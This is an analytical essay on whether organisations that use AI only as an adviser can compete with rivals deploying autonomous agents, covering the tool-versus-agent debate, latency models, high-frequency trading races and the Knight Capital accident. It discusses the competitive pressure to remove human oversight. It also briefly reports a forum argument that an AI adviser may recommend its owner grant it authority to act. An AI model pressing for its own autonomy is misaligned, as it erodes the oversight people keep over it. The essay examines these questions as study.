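# Advice-only AI users against rivals who deploy autonomous AI agents

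## Advisers, agents and the cost of waiting for a human

Some organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) only for advice, and a person acts on it. For example, an analyst reads a forecast and places the order, or a duty officer reads a warning and disconnects a computer from the network. Other organisations let the AI system place the order or disconnect the computer itself, before anyone has reviewed the decision. This saves time, but people then learn of a mistake only after the system has made it. Organisations of both kinds now compete in markets, on computer networks, in software development and in war. How much the delay of waiting for a person matters, and whether better decisions can make up for it, varies greatly from one contest to the next.

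An *adviser* is an AI system that only gives answers or recommendations, which a person must approve and carry out. Much of the literature calls this an oracle or a tool AI. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions itself, without approval of each step. An *advice-only actor* is a firm, state or group that uses AI only as an adviser. "Adviser" and "agent" describe how a system is used, so the same model can serve as either. There are also degrees in between. A system that may book a meeting room but needs a signature to spend money is an agent for the first task and an adviser for the second.

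A human is *in the loop* if a person must approve each action, *on the loop* if a person can only watch and override, and *out of the loop* if people have no part in the action. These terms describe who has authority but not how much thought goes into using it. Someone who approves 400 recommendations in an hour has nine seconds for each and is still formally in the loop. The *human filter* is the loss or gain in quality when people change, ignore or reject an AI's recommendations.

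Speed can be measured as *latency*, the time between an event and the response to it, or as *throughput*, the number of decisions or tasks completed in a given time, however long each one waits. Advice-only actors can shorten latency without an agent by using a *pre-set rule*, a response that people decide in advance and ordinary software carries out automatically. An example is a standing order to sell if a price falls below a certain figure. Such rules only cover events that somebody has foreseen.

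### The dispute over tool AI

The dispute began over safety, and speed was raised as an objection. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, discussed the work of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. A year later, Karnofsky (2012) published a long criticism of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in which he objected, among other things, that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

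Karnofsky's example of a tool, in the passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the result for a person, whereas an agent executes the action. Programmers can choose the summary wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all existing software. He therefore expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with human-level ability across most tasks) to arrive as a tool by default.

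Some of the people Karnofsky talked to had already objected that developers would build agents anyway, to outrun other teams. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. He was describing what ought to happen, and did not claim that a tool user would keep up with an agent user. If the security measures fail, the tool user is no better off than before. Karnofsky also allowed that people might let a tool skip particular steps of human review in data collection once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended, so even in his scheme the human share of the work would shrink over time.

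*Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom divides these systems more finely into oracles, which only answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next; and sovereigns, which pursue long-range objectives on their own. Bostrom held that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they differ in how people might control them and not in what they can ultimately do. This comparison leaves out time. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, adds the drawbacks that affect competition. Someone has to be present to give consent, so a shortage of people limits how many such systems can run, and work becomes very slow if a person has to understand every internal decision. A daily check would be a small burden on a system that does a vast number of tasks in between. Grace also notes a problem for advice-only actors, which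 is that oversight may be well worth having as insurance against catastrophe and still leave the overseen systems unable to compete, particularly if the catastrophe is improbable. A rival that skips oversight looks better in every year without a catastrophe.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016) made the fullest case against tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents outcompete tools because they act and learn better.

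The argument for letting AI act is economic, because buyers want the result and advice is only a substitute for it. A process that includes a human step can't run faster than that step allows. Gwern's example was high-frequency trading, where a person who accounts for half of the delay would be a crippling handicap. He added that people may also come to contribute less to quality, because those who always follow recommendations lose the skill to check them and may eventually introduce more errors than they correct. As evidence he cited OpenAI's difficulty in getting good human ratings of its models' answers, since raters easily accept text that is fluent but wrong, or that they would have to research to judge.

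A less familiar argument is that a system learns more efficiently when it can choose its own data, experiments and calculations. Suppose the task is to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". With randomly chosen examples, the number needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. If the system can pick each example, it can keep halving the remaining interval, and the number grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of 1%, that means about 7 examples instead of 100. Gwern also gives the example of a robot arm. A dataset of random movements would probably contain no successful grip to learn from, but a robot that tries, fails and adjusts will eventually produce one. Another of his examples is the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by predicting human moves and surpassed human strength by playing against itself. He also offered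 what he called a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act. He acknowledged that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

The learning argument is much weaker against an advice-only actor, though the argument about action still applies in full. Most of the "actions" that Gwern lists take place inside a computer, such as attending to one part of an input, computing for longer on a hard problem, searching for a better network design, or playing practice games. None of these needs a person's approval under the definition used here, which concerns actions on the outside world. A laboratory can train a system by trial and error in simulation and then use it purely as an adviser. The advice-only actor does gain experience from the real contest more slowly, because every trial has to wait for a person to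 carry it out.

Even a sound AI adviser may recommend that its owner let it act instead of only advising, because that may be the best plan available. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a good plan makes the best use of whatever the owner controls, including the AI itself.

Some defenders of advice-only AI argue that people can install the improvements an adviser proposes to its own design, one version after another. They grant that this is slower than letting the system rebuild itself, but think it is probably good enough, especially if the adviser can eventually explain how to build a safe agent. Karnofsky had sketched a similar self-improvement process that stops after a fixed number of rounds and yields a new tool. Whether this is good enough depends on the competition, and it may well be for a developer with a comfortable lead. The spread of trained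 agents in 2025 and 2026 makes such a lead harder to assume, though it does not show how much speed is lost by relying on advice.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputed the framing in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), which compared a language model to a forklift that makes its driver stronger and has no destination of its own. In the discussion below the post, he said that tools and agents were more a matter of specialisation than of competition. He argued that training on fixed data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, and that a thin layer of further training then turns the result into a chatbot or a trading agent. He put the share of computing power spent on the non-agentic part at 99.9%. That figure describes 2023 models and should not be applied to 2026 models, because laboratories have since used far more reinforcement learning (training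 that rewards results) to produce agents. The separation between forklift and driver has probably weakened as well.

Barak did not claim that advice-only actors would do as well economically as those who deploy agents, and he expected people to build agents. His picture is rather bad for advice-only actors, because if adviser and agent run on the same underlying model, their answers start out equally good. The advice-only actor then has to gain its advantage from human filtering of the answers, extra computation while waiting for the human, or knowledge that the rival lacks.

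In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) defend non-agentic systems on safety grounds. Their proposed "Scientist AI" combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions with explicit probabilities. They suggest it could help human scientists, help build more capable AI safely, and serve as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action does harm and block the action if the risk exceeded a set tolerance. This could help a user keep pace with rivals who deploy agents, because the check would run without waiting for a person. However, the user would no longer be using AI only for advice, since nobody would approve the individual steps.

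The authors acknowledge that a Scientist AI could easily be turned into an agent if someone asked it what to do next to reach a goal, carried out the answer, fed back the result and repeated the process. They also argue that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can change this. They hope coordination will become easier once a safer system offers many of the same benefits. The agents of 2025 and 2026 support their view of competition and create more demand for guardrails, but the success of other products doesn't show whether a Scientist AI would work.

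Karnofsky's default picture was a reasonably good forecast of the chatbots of the early 2020s. When the LessWrong post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) returned to the question eleven years later, one commenter credited him with foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern was winning in the end, because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. The spread of agents since then strengthens that verdict. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, the laboratories build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. But adoption is weak evidence about contests between rivals. A firm may buy an agent to save wages in work where no rival could exploit a delay, and such a purchase doesn't show how much a five-minute wait for a human would have hurt the firm.

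### How much speed the human step can cost

Gwern's argument about action rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. Let one full cycle, from event to completed response, take one unit of time, and let the human step take a share *h* of it. Everything else takes 1 − *h*. Removing the human step altogether leaves a cycle of length 1 − *h*, so the speed-up is at most

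1 / (1 − *h*).

If the human accounts for 50% of the cycle, removing the human makes the process at most 2 times as fast. The limit is 1.11 times if the human accounts for 10%, and 100 times if the human accounts for 99%. Gwern puts the gain in output at no more than 10% in the 10% case, but a 10% cut in time raises output by 11%.

The share depends on the machine's speed as well as the person's. If an analysis needs five minutes of computing and five minutes of human review, *h* is 50%, and automating the review can at best double the speed. If better hardware cuts the computing to five seconds and the review still takes five minutes, *h* rises to 98%, and removing the reviewer would make the process 61 times as fast. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as machines get faster.

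Waiting for a human matters less when the work includes slow physical processes. If an adviser proposes a drug, a committee takes a week to approve the trial, and the trial takes two years, then *h* is just under 1%. An agent that skipped the committee would be less than 1% faster, so an advice-only laboratory would lose little by waiting for approval.

### The response window

Amdahl's law gives the change in speed and leaves out what speed is worth. For that one needs the *response window*, the time within which a response still has most of its value. The following model is purely an illustration and comes from no published source. Let an answer of quality *q*, acted on after a delay *d*, be worth

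*q* × e^(−*d*/*T*),

where *T* stands for the response window. A delay of 0.69 *T* halves the value, and a delay equal to *T* leaves 37% of it. Suppose now that adviser and agent need the same time to compute, and that human approval adds an extra delay *D*. The two responses are worth the same when the adviser's quality exceeds the agent's by a factor of e^(*D*/*T*). For an extra delay of five minutes the factor comes to:

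| Response window *T* | Quality the adviser needs, relative to the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0035 times (0.35% better) |
| 1 hour | 1.09 times |
| 5 minutes | 2.7 times |
| 1 minute | about 150 times |
| 10 seconds | about 10^13 times |

Quality and speed trade off against each other only in a narrow range, roughly where the delay and the window are of similar length. Almost any benefit from human judgement outweighs the delay when the window is a day, but no benefit could when it is ten seconds. The only remedies then are to shorten the delay or to decide by a rule set in advance.

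The formula also gives the longest delay that a quality advantage can offset. If the advice, after the human filter, is twice as good as the agent's decision, the delay can be up to 0.69 *T*. If it is 10% better, the delay can be up to about a tenth of *T*. Quality often has a ceiling too. If it means the probability of getting the decision right, it cannot exceed 100%, so the adviser's largest possible advantage shrinks as agents improve. A perfect adviser is twice as good as an agent that is right half of the time, but only 1.11 times as good as one that is right 90% of the time. With a window *T* of one hour, that smaller advantage offsets a delay of a little over six minutes.

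Tasks with many steps disadvantage the advice-only actor more than the table shows. Twenty successive approvals at five minutes each take 100 minutes. Even with a one-day window, the adviser must then be about 7% better, compared with 0.35% for a single approval.

The smooth curve is an assumption, and in some contests it is badly wrong. In a race where second place earns nothing, the result depends on how fast the rival is. Suppose a seller offers one item at a bargain price and would leave the offer open all day. In the model, with *T* set at one day, a five-minute delay loses about a third of a percent of the value. But if a rival's agent buys the item in one second, the advice-only buyer gets nothing, however good the advice was. Cutting the approval time from five minutes to ten seconds would not help. With a deadline, the model can instead overstate the loss. If any answer before noon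 counts in full, a five-minute delay at ten o'clock loses nothing. The formula also leaves out actions that do damage, even though a fast response can be worse than none.

The model also fails where throughput matters more than latency. A reviewer who needs five minutes per recommendation gets through 12 an hour. If none of the decisions is urgent, the model predicts hardly any loss, yet a rival whose agents complete 1,200 such tasks an hour does a hundred times the work. The advice-only actor can close that gap by hiring a hundred reviewers, if it can find and pay them. Hiring doesn't reduce latency, because each recommendation still takes five minutes to review. Batch approval also raises throughput without reducing latency. A manager who signs off 500 routine changes every evening gets through many of them, but each may wait up to a day.

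When work arrives faster than people can review it, a shortage of staff also causes delay. At 15 recommendations an hour, the single reviewer falls behind by three an hour. After an eight-hour day, 24 are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait two hours before anyone reviews it. A decision with a one-hour response window could easily have tolerated the original five-minute delay, but after two hours it has lost most of its value.

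## Trading races on the London Stock Exchange

Gwern used high-frequency trading, where programs send and withdraw orders within fractions of a second, as his example of a contest in which a human step is a crippling handicap. Economists have measured how long these trading races last, who wins them and how much money the winners make. Their figures help explain why programs replaced human market makers but not investors who take days to decide.

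### How latency arbitrage works

Traders on a stock exchange post quotes, which are standing offers to buy or sell shares at a stated price. A market maker is a firm that quotes both buying and selling prices and earns the gap between them. Suppose one in London offers to buy a share at £10.00 and sell it at £10.02. An American share index then jumps in Chicago, and anyone following both markets can work out that the London share is now worth about £10.05. The offer to sell at £10.02 is out of date, and whoever accepts it gains about 3 pence a share at the market maker's expense.

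The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer while other firms send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages about each share one at a time, in the order they reach its central computer. If the cancellation arrives first, the offer disappears and nobody profits. If a buy order arrives first, its sender gets the shares, and everyone who came later, including the market maker, gets a failure notice. *Latency arbitrage* is profiting from an out-of-date price by trading on it before its owner can withdraw it.

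The firms in such a race all see the same price move and draw the same conclusion from it, so none needs a better opinion than the others. They therefore spend heavily on speed. They rent space for their computers beside the exchange's own, send signals by microwave because it is faster than cable, and build trading rules into hardware because it is faster than software.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied traders' races to profit from price gaps between a futures contract and an exchange-traded fund that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profitability of these opportunities stayed constant, according to a Richmond Fed summary of the work. The profit depends on how far one price has moved ahead of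 the other, so reacting faster determines who collects it but doesn't reduce it. The three economists estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to press a key after seeing a signal, so people were already too slow to win this race by 2005. Machines were competing only with each other during the fourteenfold acceleration that followed.

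### What the failed orders revealed

The total value of such races is hard to estimate because an exchange's usual records contain only the messages that changed something, such as a completed purchase or a successful cancellation. They omit a firm's attempt to buy if it came a moment too late, so they show a trade but not that several firms competed for it.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, got round this problem by using records of failed attempts. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies, including notices sent to traders whose requests arrived too late. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock recorded when each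 message reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, to within one microsecond (a millionth of a second).

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel quotes in the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. At least one participant had to be trying to trade, because two cancellations do not compete with each other. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. The limit was the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically 150 microseconds, plus the 29 microseconds that the fastest traders needed to respond, up to a maximum of 500 microseconds.

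By this count, an average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, only one to four pairs a day would have fallen so close together. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, although the median lead was 46 microseconds and the mean was 79. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won because the exchange's entry points took slightly different times to pass messages on. Races in one FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and about 22% of the value traded changed hands in that time.

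A person who reacted in 200 milliseconds would take 400 times as long as the longest interval the study allowed. Better training, screens or staffing could not plausibly close that gap.

The average race was worth only about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later, but there were about 71,000 races a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the annual profits at around £60 million in Britain and about $5 billion in share markets worldwide. They got the worldwide figure by applying the London rate to trading volumes elsewhere, without adjusting for differences in how other markets work. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how strictly one defines a race. It excludes bonds, currencies and futures, where similar races take place, so the total across all markets is probably larger.

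Six firms won 82% of the races, and the first loser came from the same six in about 85% of them. Even the fastest firms often lost, mostly to one another. About 90% of races ended with somebody taking the quote, and 10% with its owner withdrawing it in time. The table compares the six firms with everyone else. Its last two rows show what the owners of quotes gained or lost per trade, based on the shares' value ten seconds later. A basis point is one hundredth of one percent.

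| | Six firms with most wins | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Races won | 82% | 18% |
| Share of the quotes taken in races | 42% | 58% |
| Attempts to cancel when their own quote was at stake | 35% | 8% |
| Result on quotes taken in races | −1.70 basis points | −1.93 basis points |
| Result on quotes taken outside races | +0.35 basis points | +0.15 basis points |

Slower firms owned most of the out-of-date quotes and seldom tried to withdraw them. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that these firms receive notice of the trade before they work out that their price is wrong. Fast firms tried to withdraw their quotes far more often, but they lost nearly as much on each one they failed to withdraw in time. Speed mainly helps a firm take other firms' quotes, and it protects the firm's own quotes rather poorly.

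The winning programs needn't be AI agents. They can follow a pre-set rule such as "buy the London share if the American index rises by this much and the old price is still there", which is simple enough for firms to run in hardware. An advice-only actor could race with the same kind of program and use an AI adviser to analyse past trades and suggest better rules. The London results rule out human approval of each trade, but they don't show that a firm has to give an AI system authority to act.

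The data are eleven years old, and by 2021 the leading firms were measuring some of their advantages in nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The leads have probably shrunk since the data were collected, but human traders were already hundreds of times too slow to compete.

### How people lost the market maker's job

According to Aquilina and colleagues, people on trading floors and at desks still acted as intermediaries in the large majority of financial transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s. Like today's market-making programs, they quoted prices, watched other markets and changed their quotes when something happened. They competed with other people to trade at out-of-date prices, so a reaction time of a second or two was no handicap.

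An IBM laboratory experiment gave an early sign of how people would fare against trading programs. Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001), in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*, put the two in the same market for the first time. In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers can post or accept prices at any moment, as they can on most exchanges. In earlier experiments, markets made up only of people or only of programs had come close to the largest possible total profit, so the researchers did not expect either side to do much better than the other when they mixed the two.

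De Luca, Szostek and colleagues (2011) describe the set-up in *Studies on interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for the British government. Each of the six sessions had equal numbers of people and programs. The programs could have acted far faster than any person, so the experimenters made each one pause between actions. In five sessions the pause lasted about one second, though any new quote or trade ended it early. In the other session it lasted about five seconds, and only a completed trade could end it early.

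The programs won all six sessions. The experimenters compared each group's profit with what it would have earned if every trade had taken place at the theoretical equilibrium price, at which supply matches demand. On average, people earned 87.6% of that amount and programs earned 102.6%. A group can exceed 100% by trading at better prices than the equilibrium, at the other group's expense. But the programs gained much less than the people lost, so most of the profit people lost seems to have gone to neither group. Prices in the mixed markets also stayed away from the equilibrium, which had not happened when either group traded alone.

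The experiment is limited evidence about reaction speed, because people lost even to programs that waited one second, or five, and so were not much faster than an attentive person. Consistent calculation may have mattered as much as speed. A single slow session can't settle this. Grossklags and Schmidt, who ran related experiments in 2003, warned against relying on one session per condition because results varied so much between sessions. De Luca and Cliff reproduced the programs' advantage in 2011. Later experiments reproduced it only in part, and in markets with one or two sellers, fast programs did worse than slow ones.

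Outside the laboratory, nobody made the trading programs pause. The UK Government Office for Science published further experiments with human and automated traders that describe a "robot phase transition". People and programs trade with one another up to a certain speed, beyond which all trades are abruptly between programs, because no person can respond before the opportunity has gone. Something similar happened in market making, where people dropped out of the fastest trades altogether rather than becoming a little less profitable with each gain in computer speed.

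Around 2012, major exchanges in Europe and the United States reported that automated traders took part in between 30% and 75% of transactions. By 2021, Aquilina and colleagues were describing markets in shares, futures, government bonds, currencies and options as almost entirely electronic. Electronic trading includes orders typed by people, so the two statements are not directly comparable. Both predate the spread of AI agents in 2025 and 2026. The programs that took over market making were mostly conventional, and they did so years before language models could place an order.

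### Investors who decide over days

People who choose shares for the long term have stayed in the market. A pension fund may spend two weeks deciding whether a company will grow over the next ten years, then buy its shares from a program that reacts in microseconds. The fund still pays for the races indirectly, because market makers expect to regularly lose money on out-of-date quotes and so set a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. Everyone who trades with them pays that gap.

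Aquilina and colleagues put this cost at about 0.5 basis points of the value traded outside races, or roughly $50,000 on $1 billion. Looser and stricter definitions of a race give between 0.22 and 1.31 basis points, or $22,000 to $131,000. The full cost of trading through the gap between buying and selling prices averaged just over 3 basis points. The researchers calculated that a market design without these races, such as one that processes orders in batches, would make trading about 17% cheaper. They considered this reduction significant for large investors but too small to matter to a household saving for retirement.

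The cost matters more to investors who trade often. A fund with $1 billion that replaces its entire portfolio once a year sells $1 billion of shares and buys another $1 billion. At 0.5 basis points, it pays $100,000, or 0.01% of its assets. If two weeks of human review added even 0.1 percentage points to its annual return, the fund would gain $1 million. A fund that replaced its portfolio on each of about 250 trading days would pay $25 million a year, or 2.5% of its assets, and few investors have enough skill to earn that back.

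The pension fund's survival is nevertheless poor evidence that a slow competitor can compete with a fast one, because the two have different goals. The racing firm tries to make a few pence from a price that is wrong for a few microseconds, whereas the fund tries to own a company that other investors have undervalued for months. The fund is more like a customer of the fast firms than a rival, and it has probably gained from the disappearance of human market makers. Trading costs fell substantially as markets became electronic, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

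The participants who posted quotes without being among the fastest firms were much closer to real rivals. They earned 0.15 basis points on quotes that traders took outside races and lost 1.93 on those taken in races. Their average loss was 0.30 basis points, compared with 0.09 for the six leading firms. A business whose only income came from posting quotes would struggle with either result, although the averages turn slightly positive when the shares are valued one second after the trade instead of ten. The slower group is also mixed. Some members may be investors who wanted the shares anyway and can accept a small loss when buying them, while others may be market makers whom the races are gradually pushing out.

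Moderately faster decisions would not have spared these participants the cost. An investment committee that cut its decision time from two weeks to two days would pay the same 0.5 basis points. So would a committee replaced by an agent that decided in two seconds, because that is still thousands of times too slow to cancel a stale quote in time. Only a few firms can gain from the races, and other investors lose little by taking time to think.

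Many slow investors automate part of their work by handing large orders to an execution program, which splits each order into small pieces and sends them to the exchange over hours or days. People decide what to buy, and the program follows their instructions on timing and price. These instructions are pre-set rules too, but they expose the order to faster firms. In one theory of how races start, an execution program posts an attractive price and fast traders compete to accept it. In about 12% of the London races, the best quoted price had changed just beforehand in a way that fits this theory.

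Investors can stay in business without sharing in the gains from automated trading. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, ran laboratory markets in which public news about an asset's value arrived during trading and programs could react to it before people could. When programs that posted quotes replaced some of the human traders, the participants' total gains rose, but the whole increase went to the programs, and the remaining people were no better off than in a market without programs. Trading costs have fallen on real exchanges, which suggests that investors fare better there, perhaps because many market makers compete for their business.

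Neither the races nor the pension funds show what happens when the response window is seconds or minutes long. The London researchers counted no race longer than 3 milliseconds, even under their loosest definition. They also missed every case in which one firm was so far ahead that the others saw they were too late and sent no order. Suppose a company publishes its annual results, and one investor's agent reads them and trades within two seconds. Another investor's AI adviser reads them just as quickly, but a person takes ten minutes to approve the purchase. If the price has already risen by then, the second investor has lost the opportunity without sending an order, so the London method would record no loser. The delay would matter little only if the adviser had noticed something in the results that other traders would take days to work out.

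## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty automated trading

Knight Capital was one of the firms whose programs had replaced human market makers. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes. As a result, the firm lost over $460 million and, within a year, its independence. The software involved no AI, but like an agent it acted without anyone approving each order. The case is therefore a test of whether a slower competitor gains when a faster one has an accident.

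### The server that missed the update

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, gave the fullest public account in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The order settled the SEC's case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's trading, both for brokers and for itself, made up about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. Its SMARS software split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

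The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Orders for the exchange's programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that selected which code would run. The programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if Power Peg had been removed from every server. Technicians began copying the new code to the eight SMARS servers on 27 July, but one technician failed to copy it to the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

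Power Peg had also become dangerous since Knight last used it. It originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, if a customer ordered 500 shares, Power Peg would buy the 500 and keep buying.

Seven servers handled the morning's orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old code, Power Peg. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

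### Why people could not stop it in time

The first warnings came an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that rate they would have passed the limit within the first second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or give automatic warnings, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not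 quickly tell which system was producing the new ones.

The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old code on all eight, and further orders triggered Power Peg on those seven as well.

Knight's staff were on the loop, and 45 minutes was ample time to disconnect SMARS, but they did not know what was wrong and had no instructions to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. Popper (2012), reporting in the *New York Times*, put the cost at about $10 million a minute. If the losses grew evenly, disconnecting SMARS after one minute would have kept them to roughly that amount.

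Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to produce real quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send faulty orders.

Knight already had a pre-set rule that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit. A similar rule in SMARS, linked to the $2 million limit, could have stopped the faulty trading almost at once, faster than any person would have. The SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Neither measure would have required a person to approve orders or slowed normal trading much.

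### What approving each order would have cost

A firm whose staff approved each order would have avoided a failure on this scale, even if those staff had paid little attention. A clerk who approved one order every second without reading it would have let through 2,700 in 45 minutes, less than 0.1% of the orders SMARS sent. A proportional loss would have been around $300,000. A more attentive clerk would have noticed that the customer's order was already complete.

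The same limit on volume would have kept the firm out of the business. According to Knight Capital Group's 2012 annual report (*Form 10-K*), the firm made about 3.6 million trades a day in American shares in 2011, or 155 for every second the market was open. It earned roughly 74 cents on each, before most expenses. Reviewing each trade for one minute would take about 9,300 people. If each person cost $100,000 a year, the reviews would cost about $1 a trade, more than the firm earned on it. Five-second reviews would take 770 people and cost about 9 cents a trade.

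Knight could perhaps have afforded the five-second version, but its customers would not have accepted the delay. Brokers compared market makers on price and speed, partly using statistics that SEC rules require the firms to publish. Six weeks before the accident, Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told a congressional committee in written testimony that the firm grew out of the idea that small investors wanted faster and more reliable access to the market (Joyce, 2012). Five seconds is also far too long to leave an out-of-date quote in place, because traders in London competed for such quotes within microseconds.

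Knight's accounts show that its market-making business, which was mostly automated, earned $256 million before tax in 2011. That more than covered the $44 million loss in a division that relied more on people, serving large investors largely through personal relationships. This rough comparison is weak evidence of how well people trade, because more than half of the loss came from restructuring and the division also sold bonds and mortgages.

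### How many accidents a firm can afford

Letting software act without approval pays as long as

*g* > *p* × *L*,

where *g* is the yearly gain from doing so, *p* is the yearly probability of an accident and *L* is the loss when one happens. Automation stops paying when *p* reaches *g*/*L*.

Sources differ slightly on *L*. Knight first announced a loss of $440 million. In its later accounts, it put the trading loss at $457.6 million, and Knight Capital Group (2012) reported $461.1 million for the third quarter with related costs included. By the end of the year, legal and professional costs had brought the total to $468.1 million. The SEC's figure of "more than $460 million" is slightly higher than Knight's figure for the trading loss alone, but the difference hardly affects the result. The table uses $460 million.

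| Yearly gain from automation | Automation stops paying at one such accident every |
|---|---|
| $25 million | 18 years |
| $50 million | 9 years |
| $100 million | 4.6 years |
| $256 million (Knight's whole market-making profit in 2011) | 1.8 years |

The first three gains are assumptions. The last row fits Knight best if requiring human approval would have ended its market making, because the gain from automation is then the entire profit of that business. Knight could then have had such an accident every other year and still earned slightly more from automation than it lost, provided that it survived each accident and kept its customers.

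The loss equalled about two and a half years of Knight's profit at the 2011 rate of $187 million before tax. Knight earned about $900 million before tax from 2008 to 2011 and lost $537 million in 2012, so it made a profit of about $370 million over the five years, even with the accident included.

Knight's shareholders did much worse than this total suggests, because the formula leaves out the possibility of ruin. Knight Capital Group held $365 million in cash at the end of June, less than it lost on 1 August. The accident raised "substantial doubt" about whether the firm could stay in business, according to Knight's published auditor's note. The shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Outside investors' shares had been worth about $840 million at the end of June, so the fall cost them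 about $600 million. If *L* is $600 million, a gain of $50 million a year is worthwhile only if accidents happen less than once every twelve years. The same gamble would be much less dangerous for a bank with ten times Knight's capital.

The accident rate is the least certain number in the calculation. Knight opened in 1995 and had one accident of this size in its first 17 years, which gives an expected loss of $27 million a year. But one accident in 17 years is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every three years to one every several hundred years. Knight's record also probably overstates the risk for automated firms in general, because Knight is famous for having failed.

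Fast firms can also reduce both *p* and *L* without slowing down. A second technician makes an accident less likely, and an automatic limit makes it smaller. If a firm can cut the loss to $10 million by stopping within a minute, a yearly gain of $50 million covers five accidents a year. A slow competitor that hopes for accidents is therefore relying on its rivals to skip cheap precautions. Knight skipped them, although a rule requiring such controls had been in force for a year. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under that rule against Knight and collected a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the loss.

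### Who took over Knight's business

Some of Knight's loss went to whoever happened to be trading with it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some traders got better prices than they otherwise would have, and others got worse ones. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to the magazine The Trade, so most of the winners kept their gains. An attentive person could have sold at an inflated price during those 45 minutes, and some slow investors probably did, though others will have bought at one.

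Knight's customers left quickly. LeapRate reported that Knight's volume in equity market making was about 35% lower in August than in July, while Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) put the fall in overall American share trading at just under 10%. Knight's main competitors for small investors' orders were Citadel, Citigroup and UBS, which also matched these orders by computer, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). They were the obvious alternatives for brokers that had stopped sending orders to Knight, and probably took much of the business.

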